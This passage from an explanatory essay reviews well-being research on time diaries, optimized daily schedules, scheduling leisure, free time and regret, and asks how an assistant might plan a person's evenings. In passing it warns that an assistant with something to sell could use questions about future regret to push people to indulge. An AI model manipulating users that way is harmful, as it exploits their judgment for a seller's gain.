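An advantage of the U-index is that two people who rank their feelings in the same order get the same score, even if one uses only the middle of the scale and the other uses all of it. Their net affect could differ a lot. But as Knabe and colleagues recount, the economist Richard Layard objected that this doesn't help when people use the scale differently for good feelings and bad ones. George Loewenstein, another economist, pointed out that the result depends on which feelings the questionnaire lists. If "ecstatic" replaced "happy", the positive ratings would fall and more of everyone's day would count as unpleasant, though nobody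 felt any worse.

A small change in one rating can also change the U-index a lot. If Ruth had rated her afternoon stress at 3 instead of 4, tying it with her happiness, her U-index would have dropped from 40 to 10 percent, while her net affect would barely have changed.

Knabe and colleagues added a simpler measure, which they call episode satisfaction. They asked people how satisfied they had been during each activity, from 0 to 10, before asking about any particular emotion. This lets each person decide how much a bit of frustration matters.

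### Which hours feel best

The 2004 study tried the method on 909 employed women in Texas, who described about 14 episodes each. They felt best during leisure and when they were with friends and family, and worst during work, commuting and housework.

*The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures* (Krueger and Schkade, 2007) gives a fuller ranking. In that study, 229 employed women, also in Texas, completed the survey for each of two Wednesdays, two weeks apart. These are some of the averages for net affect.

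| Activity or company | First Wednesday | Second Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relations | 4.07 | 4.40 |
| Relaxing | 3.68 | 3.91 |
| Watching television | 3.42 | 3.35 |
| Exercising | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Childcare | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Housework | 2.73 | 2.86 |
| Commuting and travel | 2.19 | 2.22 |
| Working | 2.07 | 2.02 |
| With friends or relatives | 3.42 | 3.19 |
| With the boss | 1.88 | 2.08 |

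Work ranked last of the 22 activities in the full list on both days, and commuting ranked second to last. The average for work is still above zero, so a typical hour of it is mildly pleasant.

People spend much of their time on the activities they rate lowest. Knabe and colleagues interviewed 366 full-time employees in Berlin and Magdeburg, who also gave low ratings to work, commuting and housework. Those three activities took up 7 hours and 42 minutes of an average day, nearly half their waking time, even though the average included Sundays and days off.

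The broad pattern seems to hold beyond Texas and Germany. *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience* (Ayuso-Mateos, Miret and colleagues, 2013) used a version of the method that took at most 15 minutes with 47,222 adults in China, Ghana, India, Mexico, Russia, South Africa and Spain. The details varied by country, but leisure activities tended to feel similar to one another and different from work and chores. To save time, many participants described only a morning, afternoon or evening, so the study provides less evidence about whole days.

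Such a ranking doesn't establish that anyone should rearrange their week to match it. The people who exercise on a Wednesday are mostly people who like exercise, so their average may not apply to someone who has to be talked into it.

### How far to trust the ratings

If the ratings were mostly noise, a woman's score on one Wednesday would tell a researcher little about her score on the next. Krueger and Schkade treat each score as a true value plus a random error. If the errors on the two days are unrelated and equally large on average, the correlation between the scores equals

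variance of the true values / total variance

which is the share of the differences between people that is real and lasting. For net affect it was 0.64. The U-index managed only 0.50, probably in part because turning each episode into a yes or no throws information away.

These figures are low compared with 0.96 for household income, but they aren't bad for a survey about feelings. A question about overall life satisfaction did no better, at 0.59, even though life satisfaction should hardly change in two weeks, while people's experiences differ from one Wednesday to another. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* reports higher figures for other versions of the satisfaction question, about 0.67 for single questions and about 0.80 for a scale that averages five.

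Averages for activities are much steadier than scores for individuals. Across the 22 activities, the averages from the two Wednesdays correlated at 0.96. A researcher can therefore be confident that people generally feel worse commuting than relaxing, but still be fairly unsure how good one woman's day was.

Krueger and Schkade also asked why some women scored higher than others on both days. They replaced each woman's ratings with the sample's average for whatever she was doing, so that only her schedule could affect her score. These substitute scores accounted for about 1 percent of the stable differences between women. Almost all the rest arose because some women felt better than others whatever they were doing.

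This complicates training an assistant on mood ratings. A system that compared users with one another would mostly learn who is cheerful, and might credit their schedules for it. It would do better to compare each user's hours with that user's other hours. Schedules could still matter despite the 1 percent figure. The women all had jobs and were describing a Wednesday, so their days were probably rather alike. And if one woman loves cooking and the rest are indifferent to it, the substitution attributes her enjoyment to her character rather than her plans.

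Some feelings depend on the situation more than others do. Depression varied more between women than within any one woman's day. Stress and impatience for an episode to end varied more within the day, so a better plan for the evening is more likely to change them.

A consistent measure can still be inaccurate, so researchers have also compared the diaries with experience sampling. The original study found that the two methods gave similar averages across groups, but this is a fairly easy test because individual errors can cancel out. *A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method and the Experience Sampling Method* used a harder test, applying both methods to the same moments in two studies, and found that agreement varied considerably with what was being compared. The diaries work well for ranking activities across a population, but to learn how Ruth feels at half past eight, an assistant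 would be safer asking her then, if she doesn't mind the interruption.

### Good days and unsatisfying lives

Even perfect ratings could miss something that people care about, and the study by Knabe and colleagues suggests that they do. Along with the 366 employees, the researchers interviewed 348 people who had been out of work for at least a year. On a scale from 0 to 10, the employees rated their satisfaction with life as a whole at 7.1 on average, and the unemployed rated theirs at 4.6. Yet when both groups went through the previous day, their net affect was practically identical, at 4.23 for the employees and 4.24 for the unemployed. The U-index was 15 percent for one group and 17 percent for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

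Being unemployed did make people feel worse. They enjoyed television, meals and seeing friends less than the employees did. To measure this effect, Knabe and colleagues calculated what would happen if the employees kept their schedules but felt as the unemployed did during each activity except work, for which the unemployed had no ratings. The employees' net affect fell by 0.45 points. But the unemployed also spent their time differently, which made up for this by raising their average by 0.46 points. They had no working hours to lower it, and they spent nearly twice as long socializing.

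The Sunday results fit this explanation. Most employees are also off work that day, and their net affect was 5.58, compared with 4.68 for the unemployed. However, only 120 people described a Sunday, and the gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for income, health and other factors.

The study has other weaknesses. Only about 15 percent of the unemployed people interviewers approached agreed to take part, and those having a terrible time may have been the most likely to refuse. It also did not follow the same people from a job into unemployment. Still, sampling does not easily explain why life satisfaction differed by 2.5 points while net affect did not differ.

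Knabe and colleagues think that the unemployed got used to their days but kept measuring their lives against having a job, which people value for the meaning it gives them and because others expect it. They also mention that people may exaggerate whatever the question brings to mind when they judge their whole life. The interviewers recruited the unemployed in job centres and held some of the interviews there, which probably reminded them that they had no job. But this kind of exaggeration wouldn't explain why the same people enjoyed their dinner less.

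Measurement error is only part of the reason that good days and satisfying lives are not more closely related. In the Texas data, net affect and life satisfaction had a correlation of 0.31. Krueger and Schkade corrected this for unreliability by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, 0.31/√(0.64 × 0.59), which gives about 0.50. Even with perfect measurement, many people with pleasant days would be dissatisfied with their lives, and many with unpleasant days would be satisfied.

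Unemployed people felt worse while looking for a job than during any other activity. Their net affect during the search was 0.83, and their strongest feeling was negative 44 percent of the time. The danger is that an assistant trained to make their days feel better would advise them to stop looking for work.

### Worthwhile but not much fun

Single activities show a similar pattern. Some of the unemployed Germans had spent part of the previous day on further education, which is about as close as the study comes to Ruth's Spanish. It ranked twelfth of their 16 activities by net affect, well below television, and they reported about three times as much stress as when watching television. By episode satisfaction, it ranked sixth, above television. Fewer than twenty people had spent time on further education, so the exact ranks mean little.

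Childcare gives firmer evidence, because about 70 of the employees had done some. Their net affect was much lower while looking after children (4.0) than while watching television (5.3), but their episode satisfaction was almost the same (7.1 and 7.3). Parents apparently value something about time with their children besides feeling happy or relaxed.

An hour's score depends partly on which feelings the researchers count. Krueger and Schkade also asked the women how competent and how interested they had felt, but left both out of net affect. Had they included them, absorbing and difficult activities might have scored better. Kahneman wrote in 1999 that a purely hedonic concept of momentary utility would not be adequate. When critics complained that the U-index missed too much, Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues replied in *Rejoinder* (2009) that they had never offered it as a measure of every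 aspect of well-being.

Researchers can ask about meaning separately from feelings. In some years the Bureau of Labor Statistics has added a well-being module to its time-use survey. Interviewers pick three of the previous day's activities and ask how happy, sad, tired or stressed the person felt during each, and how meaningful it was. An assistant could ask Ruth the same things about her Spanish. If she said it was dull and that it mattered to her, the assistant would have a more accurate record than net affect gives, but it would still need a rule for weighing the two answers when it planned her Tuesday.

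## What would a day planned for happiness look like, and would it work?

Ruth's assistant could set meaning aside and plan her Tuesday by feelings alone. If it chose activities to maximize ratings multiplied by minutes, it would give all sixteen hours to the highest-rated activity, which was intimate relations in the Texas surveys.

Kroll and Pokutta (2013), in *Just a perfect day?*, used the ratings from the original Day Reconstruction study to calculate which division of 16 waking hours would produce the most happiness. Their plan includes 106 minutes of intimate relations, 82 of socializing and 36 of work.

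### Why the best activity doesn't get the whole day

The calculation depends on diminishing returns, the assumption that each extra minute of an activity adds less happiness than the one before. Suppose Ruth has 150 minutes to divide between the series (t₁ minutes) and the call to her friend (t₂ minutes), and a minute of the call adds twice as much happiness as a minute of the series. Without diminishing returns, her total happiness is t₁ + 2t₂. Moving a minute from the series to the call always adds one unit, so the total is highest when she spends all 150 minutes on the call.

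With diminishing returns, her happiness might instead be

√t₁ + 2√t₂

The first minute of the series now adds 1, and the minute after the hundredth adds only about 0.05. In the best plan, the last minute of each activity adds the same amount, since otherwise Ruth could gain by moving a minute from one to the other. The last minute adds 1/(2√t₁) for the series and 1/√t₂ for the call. These are equal when t₂ = 4t₁, which gives 30 minutes of the series and 120 of the call. The total is 27.4, compared with 24.5 if she only talks to her friend and 26.0 if she splits the time evenly.

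The square root is an assumption, because a rating of how an activity felt on average doesn't show how quickly the enjoyment fades. Assuming a different curve changes the plan a lot. In each row below, the call still counts double.

| Happiness from t minutes | Minutes of the series | Minutes of the call |
|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 150 |
| t^0.8 | 4.5 | 145.5 |
| √t | 30 | 120 |
| ln t | 50 | 100 |

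Kroll and Pokutta's results vary in the same way. Their optimal day contains 16 activities lasting 33 to 106 minutes each, according to *Just a perfect day* (Dobson, 2012). But they also calculated a purely hedonistic day, with 619 minutes of intimate relations, 103 of socializing, no work, and two minutes with the children. Adamas Nemesis' blog post *The Surprising Path to a Happy Everyday Life* attributes the difference to the curve used to model how fast people tire of an activity, and says a logarithmic curve produces the 106-minute figure. If so, more than eight hours of the day depend on which curve is chosen.

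Neither plan would work for someone with a full-time job. The first allows 36 minutes for work and 33 for commuting, and no employer would pay a full salary for 36 minutes of work. The calculation counts only how work feels, not the income it brings. Baucells and Sarin (2010), in *Optimizing Happiness*, built a model closer to ordinary life, in which people enjoy both leisure and the things they buy, but have to work to pay for those things. Pokutta told Klipp (2012) that his own schedule was a thought experiment, not advice on how people should spend their time.

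A sum over activities also leaves out what a person did before each one. It leaves out the effort of switching between them too, and a day with sixteen activities has at least fifteen switches, which would wear most people out.

There is also some evidence against the premise. Henwood, Guerreiro and colleagues (2022), in *The duration of daily activities has no impact*, tracked people's momentary happiness and found that those who spent longer in happier activities didn't report being happier overall. The same was true in a student sample and in a panel from several countries. The extra time may do people little good, or it may do them good that they overlook when reporting their overall happiness, much as people ignored the length of film clips when ranking them. Henwood and colleagues see the result as a challenge to the tools used to measure happiness.

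### What good days have in common

In *What does a good day look like?*, Folk, Henninger and Dunn (2026) started from whole days instead of adding up activities. They used the 2013 and 2021 rounds of the American Time Use Survey, when interviewers asked people whether they had felt better, the same or worse yesterday compared with a typical day (for a Monday, a typical Monday). After leaving out the worse days, the researchers had 9,286 diaries from 2013 and 6,196 from 2021. About 30 percent of these described a better day.

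They then trained a model called a random forest to tell the better days from the typical ones by the minutes people spent on more than 100 activities. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which sorts days by a series of questions, such as whether someone spent more than 40 minutes with friends. Each tree learns its questions from a random part of the data. The method can pick up patterns that a simple regression misses, such as a benefit that levels off.

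The model correctly identified 59 percent of the better days and 67 percent of the typical ones in 2021 diaries that the researchers had held back from training. That averages 63 percent, a real but weak improvement on the 50 percent expected from guessing. Of the 505 days it labelled as better, people had described only 216 that way, so an assistant that used it to congratulate people on a good day would be wrong more often than right.

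To see how much of each activity went with a good day, the researchers used the model to recalculate each person's chance of having one with no socializing, then with 15 minutes, and so on up to 16 hours, and averaged the results. The chance of a good day rose with up to about two hours of socializing, or less than one hour in 2021, and then levelled off. It kept rising for five or six hours of time with friends. The survey counts an activity as socializing only if socializing is its main purpose, whereas time with friends includes anything people do in their company. Perhaps most people have had enough of sitting and talking after two hours but would still enjoy a day's hike with friends.

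Working up to about six hours made no difference to the chance of a good day, but beyond that the chance fell steeply. Someone who works every Monday compares one working Monday with others, so their standard for a good day already includes the usual amount of work. The result therefore doesn't show that five hours of work feel as good as five hours off.

Spending any time relaxing was associated with a lower chance of a good day, and about 70 percent of that time went to television and films. Yet the women in Texas had rated relaxing and television among the most pleasant parts of their day. A planner would give Ruth more of the series if it learned from ratings of single hours, but none if it learned from these good days.

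*What Makes a Good Day?*, a 2025 preprint, reported "clear tipping points", a phrase missing from the abstract published in 2026. By then The Independent had printed a formula for the perfect day: six hours with family, two with friends, an hour and a half of socializing, six hours of work, a 15-minute commute, two hours of exercise and at most one of screen time. That adds up to 18.75 hours, not counting sleep or meals. The article's writer noticed the problem and suggested combining activities. The problem arises because the model changes one activity at a time and keeps the rest of the day the same, so it can add five hours with friends without taking them from anything else.

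### Why a pattern in diaries isn't a plan

A formula that fitted into 24 hours could still fail, because the diaries show what people did on good days, not what made those days good. A made-up record of Ruth's evenings shows how large the error can be.

Say that in 100 evenings she has energy on 40 and is tired on 60. She has a good evening 60 percent of the time when she has energy and 20 percent of the time when she is tired, whether or not she calls her friend, so in this example calling doesn't affect how the evening goes. But she is more likely to call when she has energy, and does so on 30 of those evenings and only 10 of the tired ones.

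Her diary will then contain 40 evenings with a call, of which 18 + 2 = 20 were good, or 50 percent. Of the 60 evenings without a call, 6 + 10 = 16 were good, or 27 percent. Calling seems to nearly double her chance of a good evening. If her assistant schedules calls for the tired evenings on this basis, those evenings will still be good 20 percent of the time.

Folk and colleagues think something like this helps explain their result for relaxing, because people who feel low probably spend more time on the sofa. They call their findings descriptive. In both years, travel to meals was among the three activities that best separated good days from typical ones, and they suggest that the drive matters because it leads to a restaurant. An assistant that took the pattern literally would schedule drives for Ruth even when she had no meal to go to. Folk and colleagues add that outgoing, healthy people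 may both socialize more and report more good days.

Comparing a person's days with each other removes the differences between people, but not the differences between that person's own lively and tired evenings. In *Exploring Daily Emotional Well-Being through Personalized Data Analysis* (2026), 72 of 220 days were happier than usual for that person. On those days, people were more active, used their devices more and slept slightly worse. An assistant that treated these as causes of happiness would recommend more screen time and worse sleep. The researchers also tried to predict happiness scores from daily behaviour. They had little data, and their predictions were about as accurate as guessing the overall average every time.

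An assistant could learn more by running an experiment. With Ruth's permission, it could pick at random between two suggestions on evenings when they look about equally good, and later compare how the evenings went. It would have to group the evenings by what it suggested, whether or not she followed the suggestion. Otherwise her lively evenings would distort the result again.

### Putting fun on the calendar

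Scheduling an activity may change how it feels. Across 13 studies, *The Calendar Mindset* (Tonietto and Malkoc, 2016) compares leisure scheduled for a fixed time with leisure that was spontaneous or only roughly planned.

One study took place on a campus during final exams. The researchers gave tickets for free coffee and a cookie to 148 students who were out studying. Some students picked an exact time, which the researchers wrote on the ticket, and others could come at any time within a two-hour window. Those who came at a fixed time rated their enjoyment of the break 6.48 out of 9, and those with the window rated it 7.57.

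But only 26 percent of the students with a window came, while 49 percent of those with a fixed time did, which makes the ratings hard to compare. The students who came without a fixed time may have been the ones who most wanted coffee, and they could come when they wanted it. Tonietto and Malkoc saw no reason to expect such a difference. They checked that both groups had studied for about five hours and had waited about equally long, but neither check measures how much anyone wanted coffee.

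Attendance also matters, because a student gets no benefit from a break she skips. Suppose she would rate whatever she does instead at w. A fixed-time ticket then gains 0.49 × (6.48 − w) on average, and a ticket with a window gains 0.26 × (7.57 − w). The fixed time does more good whenever w is below about 5.3, which may well be the case for someone cramming for an exam.

In another study, 160 online workers chose a funny ten-minute video. Some watched it at once, while others scheduled it in their calendars for one of the next few days. The second group enjoyed it less, rating it 5.43 out of 7 compared with 5.83. Fourteen of the 97 people who had to come back never did. They were probably the least keen, so their absence should have raised that group's score. That makes the result more convincing than the coffee study's, although the difference is small and only just statistically significant.

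The other 11 studies asked people to imagine an outing. In one, 163 students imagined getting frozen yogurt with a friend. They looked forward to it less if they had fixed it for four o'clock the next day (4.92) than if they had agreed to go at some point within a gap of a few hours (5.28) or had bumped into the friend and gone straight away (5.42). The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant. Tonietto and Malkoc conclude that people don't need spontaneity to enjoy themselves. They think a fixed time breaks up an activity that ought to flow freely, which makes it feel like work.

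People looked forward less to test-driving a car when they had scheduled it the day before, but scheduling made no difference to how they felt about taking a car to be washed. This also fits the explanation, because a chore already feels like work.

Imagined outings are weaker evidence than real ones because people are often wrong about what will spoil their fun. In one experiment in *Worth the wait?*, people expected to enjoy a game less if they played it before a laborious task rather than after, but they were wrong. Tonietto and Malkoc repeated their first study six times with different activities and calendars, but no independent team seems to have tested the effect, which is plausible and probably modest.

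In *3 research-based ways to maximize the fun of leisure activities*, Grabmeier reports Malkoc's advice to plan fun for "after work" instead of 6 p.m. and to schedule nothing right after it. In one study, people enjoyed a comedy video less when they knew another would follow, even though they could expect to enjoy that one too. An assistant that fills every gap in a calendar could therefore make leisure less enjoyable, because each entry sets a fixed end time for the one before.

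Other psychologists encourage planning for pleasure. Rodriguez, in *A Smart Schedule for Contentment*, quotes the psychologist Lahnna Catalino, who recommends regularly setting aside time for things like gardening or seeing friends, and notes that therapists often advise the same. People can follow both kinds of advice by reserving an evening without setting an exact time. Ruth's assistant might keep Thursday free for her friend and let the two of them choose the hour. Studying Spanish is more like the car wash, so a fixed half hour would probably do little to spoil it and make her more likely to study at all.

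An activity's average rating is therefore a poor guide to how it will feel when an assistant assigns it. The people who gave the ratings mostly liked the activity, and they had usually chosen when to do it and for how long. Many also had company. In *Everything Is Better Together*, Folk and Dunn analysed 105,766 episodes from American time diaries and found that people rated every common activity as more enjoyable with others than alone. If Ruth's assistant sends her for a solitary run at 6:40 because runners report being happy, few of the conditions behind those reports will hold.

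### Too much free time

An assistant might avoid these problems by clearing Ruth's calendar instead of filling it. It could take over errands, decline meetings and let her decide how to use the free time. This should help up to a point.

In *Having Too Little or Too Much Time*, Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield examined free time and life satisfaction in two surveys covering 35,375 Americans. In the larger one, 21,736 people kept a diary for a day and rated their lives from 0 to 10. Satisfaction rose with free time up to about two hours a day, was highest between two and five, and fell beyond five. In the other survey, which covered only people with jobs, satisfaction levelled off after about two hours but didn't clearly fall, perhaps because hardly any of them had more than five hours free.

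These effects are tiny. Free time accounted for 0.3 percent of the differences in satisfaction in the diary survey. On the fitted curve, someone with ten free hours is only about 0.2 points lower on the ladder than someone at the peak. Sharif and colleagues also acknowledge that the direction of cause is uncertain. Depression, for instance, can make a person dissatisfied and also unable to keep up with obligations, which leaves them with long empty days.

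They tested this with an experiment, but they couldn't give people months of extra leisure, so they asked them to imagine it. Participants who imagined having 15 free minutes a day for at least six months expected their well-being to be 5.52 out of 7. Those who imagined three and a half hours expected 6.00, and those who imagined seven hours expected 5.88. The drop from 6.00 to 5.88 could be due to chance.

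How people spend their free time seems to matter more than how much they have. In the diaries, satisfaction didn't fall with long hours of social leisure, or of leisure that most people consider productive, such as hobbies and exercise. In a second experiment that asked people to imagine having free time, seven hours a day seemed worse than three and a half only to those told to imagine wasting it. That instruction nearly guarantees the result, but the diary finding doesn't depend on it.

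The value of an hour that an assistant frees therefore depends on who gets it. A parent with 15 minutes to herself would probably gain a lot from another hour. Ruth already has two and a half hours most evenings, which is within the best range, so she has less to gain from another. A retired man who lives alone may already have seven hours, and an assistant that takes over his shopping could remove his only conversation of the day.

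## Is regret a reliable guide to how time should have been spent?

An assistant could ask Ruth afterwards whether an evening was good for her, instead of trying to predict it. If she says on Tuesday morning that she regrets watching the third episode, she is making her own judgment, knowing how the evening went. She knew less when she named her ideal on Sunday, and she was tempted when she pressed play on Monday.

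Regret also covers what a person didn't do, which mood ratings leave out. *Past and future regret and missed opportunities* defines it as the emotion people feel when they think about how a different decision would have made their present situation better.

People seem to regret different things depending on how much time has passed. An assistant that asks about regrets the next morning could get the opposite answer from the one it would get five years later.

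### Recent regrets and old ones

Most theories of self-control assume that people regret giving in to temptation. *Repenting Hyperopia* (Kivetz and Keinan, 2006) argues that this is true only at first, and that in the long run people regret having resisted. It calls excessive restraint hyperopia, or far-sightedness.

In the working-paper version of the article, Keinan and Kivetz describe a study of 31 travellers waiting for flights and 32 visitors to a city park. Each person recalled a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure. The researchers randomly assigned people to recall a choice from either last week or at least five years ago, and one in which they had chosen either work or pleasure. Participants then rated their current regret about the choice from 1 to 7. Those who had chosen pleasure also rated their guilt, and those who had chosen work rated their sense of missing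 out.

| Average rating | Last week | Five or more years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Regret at choosing work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Regret at choosing pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Sense of missing out after choosing work | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Guilt after choosing pleasure | 3.4 | 1.7 |

An assistant trained on last week's regrets would learn very little, because the difference between 2.0 and 2.2 could easily be chance. If it learned from the older regrets, it would recommend pleasure.

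In another study, Keinan and Kivetz asked 69 students, one week after their winter break, about either that break or the one a year earlier. The students rated their agreement with six statements from 1 to 5. Three were about whether they should have enjoyed themselves, travelled or spent more, and three were about whether they should have studied, worked or saved more. The researchers subtracted the average for the second set from the average for the first, so a positive score means more regret about missed fun than about missed work or saving. The score was −0.5 for the break that had just ended and 0.7 for the one a year earlier.

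The researchers also questioned 24 alumni of the same university at a reunion forty years after graduation. Compared with both groups of students, the alumni were more inclined to regret too much self-control during their winter breaks. They also felt less guilt and a stronger sense of having missed out.

### Why the answer might change

Keinan and Kivetz think guilt fades but the sense of missing out doesn't. Someone who goes to a party instead of working breaks a rule about putting work first, which feels bad at the time but matters less later. Someone who works through a party loses only one evening and can expect other parties. She takes years to notice how many she has skipped and that a few of them would never happen again.

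The evidence that guilt fades is stronger than the evidence that a sense of missing out grows. In one scenario, 124 students read about one person who had eaten chocolate cake and another who had chosen fruit salad. They rated the cake eater's present guilt at 3.8 if the dessert was yesterday, 2.8 if it was a year ago and 1.8 if it was five years ago. Their ratings of how much the salad eater felt she had missed out hardly changed. Ratings of missing out also did not rise significantly in two similar scenarios, about a cruise and a celebration.

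In the study of travellers and park visitors, people rated their feelings of guilt or missing out right after rating their regret. They may have tried to keep their answers consistent, so the close match between the ratings doesn't prove that these feelings caused the regret.

Even if guilt fades, the later judgment isn't necessarily the better one. A student who skipped revision to go to a party may stop feeling guilty because she passed anyway, because she has forgiven herself, or because she has forgotten how hard the following week was. Only the first reason is evidence that going to the party was a good decision.

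Judging later does have one clear advantage, because a person can see what her choices added up to only by looking back over the whole period. Any single evening of overtime may be worth it, and she may approve of each one the next morning, though she would never have agreed to ten years of them.

### How well the finding holds up

The 63 travellers and park visitors were split into four groups of about 16. The fall in regret about pleasure, from 2.2 to 1.4, just reaches statistical significance on a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass because it tests for a difference only in the predicted direction. All four regret averages were below the middle of the scale, so even the people who regretted working didn't regret it much.

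A bigger problem is that people chose which decision to recall. Someone asked about last week may remember staying late on Wednesday to finish a report. If she is asked about a decision at least five years old, she has forgotten the ordinary Wednesdays and remembers missing a friend's wedding because of work. Her regret will be higher for the old decision even if her feelings about each decision never changed. Pleasures have the same problem, because people are more likely to remember a wonderful trip than a wasted afternoon.

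The cake and salad scenario avoids this by fixing the decision, but it measures only what people believe about other people's regret. The winter breaks are a reasonable compromise, since everyone had one. Still, the students answered a week into term, when they may have been behind on their reading and couldn't yet know whether that would matter. They had already seen their grades when they judged the earlier break. The alumni were at a reunion, which makes people more likely to think of parties, and those whose careers had suffered because they studied too little may not have attended.

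A later study in the same paper gave a weaker result. About 80 students recalled choosing between pleasure and work or study. For choices made the previous week, their average regret was 2.8 for choosing pleasure and 1.4 for choosing work. For choices made at least five years earlier, regret was only slightly higher for work, at 2.5 compared with 2.2 for pleasure.

No independent team appears to have repeated the original studies, and no participant in them rated the same decision twice. Debt offers an indirect test, because overspending is a clear case of giving in to temptation and has lasting consequences. *Debt-related regret and well-being in people resolving problem debts* (Feeney, McNair and Andelic, 2025) analysed 601 regrets from 260 clients of a debt-resolution company. On average, only 37 percent of a person's regrets concerned spending or other financial decisions. The figure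 was 42 percent among those who mostly blamed their own decisions, and more than a third of that group didn't mention spending.

Feeney and colleagues suggest that regret about spending may fade even when the spending has done serious damage, but they questioned each person only once, so they couldn't observe this. Their participants also more often regretted things they had done than things they had failed to do (50 percent to 34 percent). Regret about an action may last longer when the person is still paying for it every month.

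### Asking people to imagine their regret

An assistant suggesting something for tonight can't wait five years, but it could ask Ruth to imagine looking back. In *Remedying Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz (2008) tested how this affects people's choices. They offered 122 students entry in a lottery for either a $30 drugstore voucher or a year's subscription to a nightlife magazine. Before choosing, some students predicted which prize they would regret more.

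| When the students imagined looking back | Share choosing the magazine |
|---|---|
| In ten years | 68% |
| Tomorrow | 34% |
| At some unspecified time | 38% |
| No question about regret | 40% |

The students' choices depended on the date they were asked to imagine. Those given no date chose much like those who imagined tomorrow, so an assistant that just asks "Will you regret this?" will probably get an answer about short-term regret.

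The effect also appeared in shops. On a bus to a shopping mall, 57 people considered which purchase they would regret more, an expensive garment they loved or a cheaper, equally useful one. On the way back, those who had imagined their regret in ten years said that 43 percent of their purchases were things they wanted but didn't need, compared with 26 percent for those who had imagined their regret the next day. Two judges who didn't know the hypothesis also rated the first group's purchases as more pleasurable. However, the reported test statistic implies that the researchers counted each purchase as a separate observation. Because one shopper's purchases tend to be similar, the result is less certain than it looks.

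In another experiment, 74 students predicted, three days before Thanksgiving weekend, how they would look back on it. Afterward, those who had imagined looking back in forty years reported spending $134 on average, compared with $93 for those who had imagined looking back the following week, though that difference could be chance. The forty-year group also made a larger share of its purchases for pleasure.

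These studies show that asking people about distant regret changes what they do, but not that it improves their decisions. Nobody could know yet whether the shoppers would be glad in ten years that they had bought the expensive clothes. Keinan and Kivetz point out in their working paper that sellers of luxury goods could use such questions to encourage people to indulge, and an assistant with something to sell could do the same.

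Questions about real past decisions can also affect what people do next. In the study of 80 students, participants chose either $5 or four chocolate truffles as thanks. Of the 18 who had just recalled choosing work at least five years earlier, 12 took the truffles, compared with 8 of the 21 who had recalled the same kind of choice from last week. An assistant that regularly asks Ruth about her regrets may therefore change how she spends her evenings.

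Attempts to repeat the work on imagined regret have had mixed results. In *Let Your Older Self Decide*, a diploma thesis in Vienna, Kastner (2014) offered people a choice between a concert voucher and a drugstore voucher. Those who imagined their regret in ten years chose the concert more often than those who weren't asked about regret. They didn't choose it significantly more often than those who imagined their regret tomorrow, even on a one-tailed test, although they rated the concert as more attractive. Kastner analysed only 81 of 145 recruits and discarded a second sample because its answers were inconsistent, so the thesis is only modest evidence for the original finding.

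*Consumption Threshold at Which Virtue Products Become Vice Products* found the reverse in an experiment with beer. Students who took a ten-year view expected less regret about choosing non-alcoholic beer over alcoholic beer than students who thought about tomorrow. The researchers had predicted that beer wouldn't show the usual pattern, because drinking past a certain amount does harm.

Keinan and Kivetz accept such exceptions and limit their claim to dilemmas in which the pleasure is worth having and the right choice isn't obvious. When someone knows what she ought to do and fails to do it, they expect the guilt may last. One of their examples is watching television late at night, because people who turn it off don't feel they have missed anything. So Ruth may never become glad that she watched a third episode.

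### Things left undone

The psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found a different change over time. In *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* (1994), they reported that actions cause more regret in the short term, but inaction causes more in the long run.

In one study, 32 people at bus stops and laundromats in Ithaca, New York, thought of their biggest regrets from the past week and from their whole lives. For the past week, 47 percent most regretted something they hadn't done, compared with 84 percent for their whole lives.

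Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, repeated the comparison with 2,600 visitors to a Chicago science museum. Inaction was the bigger regret for 42 percent of those asked about the last few days and 49 percent of those asked about their lives. The difference was in the same direction as in the 1994 study, but it was 7 percentage points instead of 37. *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists an earlier replication by other researchers as mixed. They found weaker effects in three designs and no such pattern in the design later used at the museum.

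Richardson and Gilovich suspect that many of the museum's visitors were children, who haven't had long to regret what they didn't do. This fits with the writer Daniel Pink's survey of 4,489 Americans. In *Why missed opportunities haunt us*, he reports that 20-year-olds regret actions and inactions about equally often, while older people mostly regret inactions.

Richardson and Gilovich also describe why regrets about inaction last, and their reasons are grounds for caution about training AI assistants on those regrets. People exaggerate how well things would have gone if they had acted, and the worries that held them back come to seem less serious. At sixty, Ruth may imagine herself chatting happily in Madrid and forget how exhausted she used to be at eight in the evening.

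The difference between actions and inactions doesn't explain the results on work and pleasure. Keinan and Kivetz point out that working and going to a party are both actions, so by that explanation regret about both should have faded. The two accounts can lead to opposite predictions about the same evening. If studying Spanish is the responsible choice and a party is the indulgent one, Keinan and Kivetz's account predicts that Ruth will eventually regret having studied. If Spanish is something she always meant to learn, Gilovich's account predicts that she will regret having skipped it.

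*The Ideal Road Not Taken* (2018), a later paper by Gilovich and Shai Davidai, helps to separate these cases by distinguishing failures to do one's duty from failures to become the person one hoped to be. According to the Blog Herald, Gilovich thinks regrets about duty are easier to resolve, while regrets about the ideal self are vaguer and tend to last. One of his examples is a person who "frittered away" time she could have spent learning an instrument. Ness Labs' *The psychology of regret* describes a study in which 76 percent of participants regretted things they could have done and 24 percent regretted things they ought to have done. Ruth is therefore more likely to regret neglecting Spanish if she dreams of speaking it than if her employer wants her to learn it.

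People's biggest regrets also don't suggest that they generally wish they had worked less. *What we regret most . . . and why* combined 11 studies that ranked such regrets and found that education came first, career second and leisure sixth. It also found that people's biggest regrets are in areas where they see the greatest opportunity to do things differently. Someone can enrol in a course at fifty, so she may regret a missed education more than a loss she can do nothing about, even if that loss did her more harm.

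### What people remember of an evening

To regret an evening accurately, Ruth would have to remember what it was like. In the experiment with film clips, people ignored how long a clip had lasted when they ranked it, which psychologists call duration neglect. The *peak-end rule* describes what seems to count instead. People judge a past experience roughly by the average of its most intense moment and its last one:

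remembered value ≈ (peak + end) / 2

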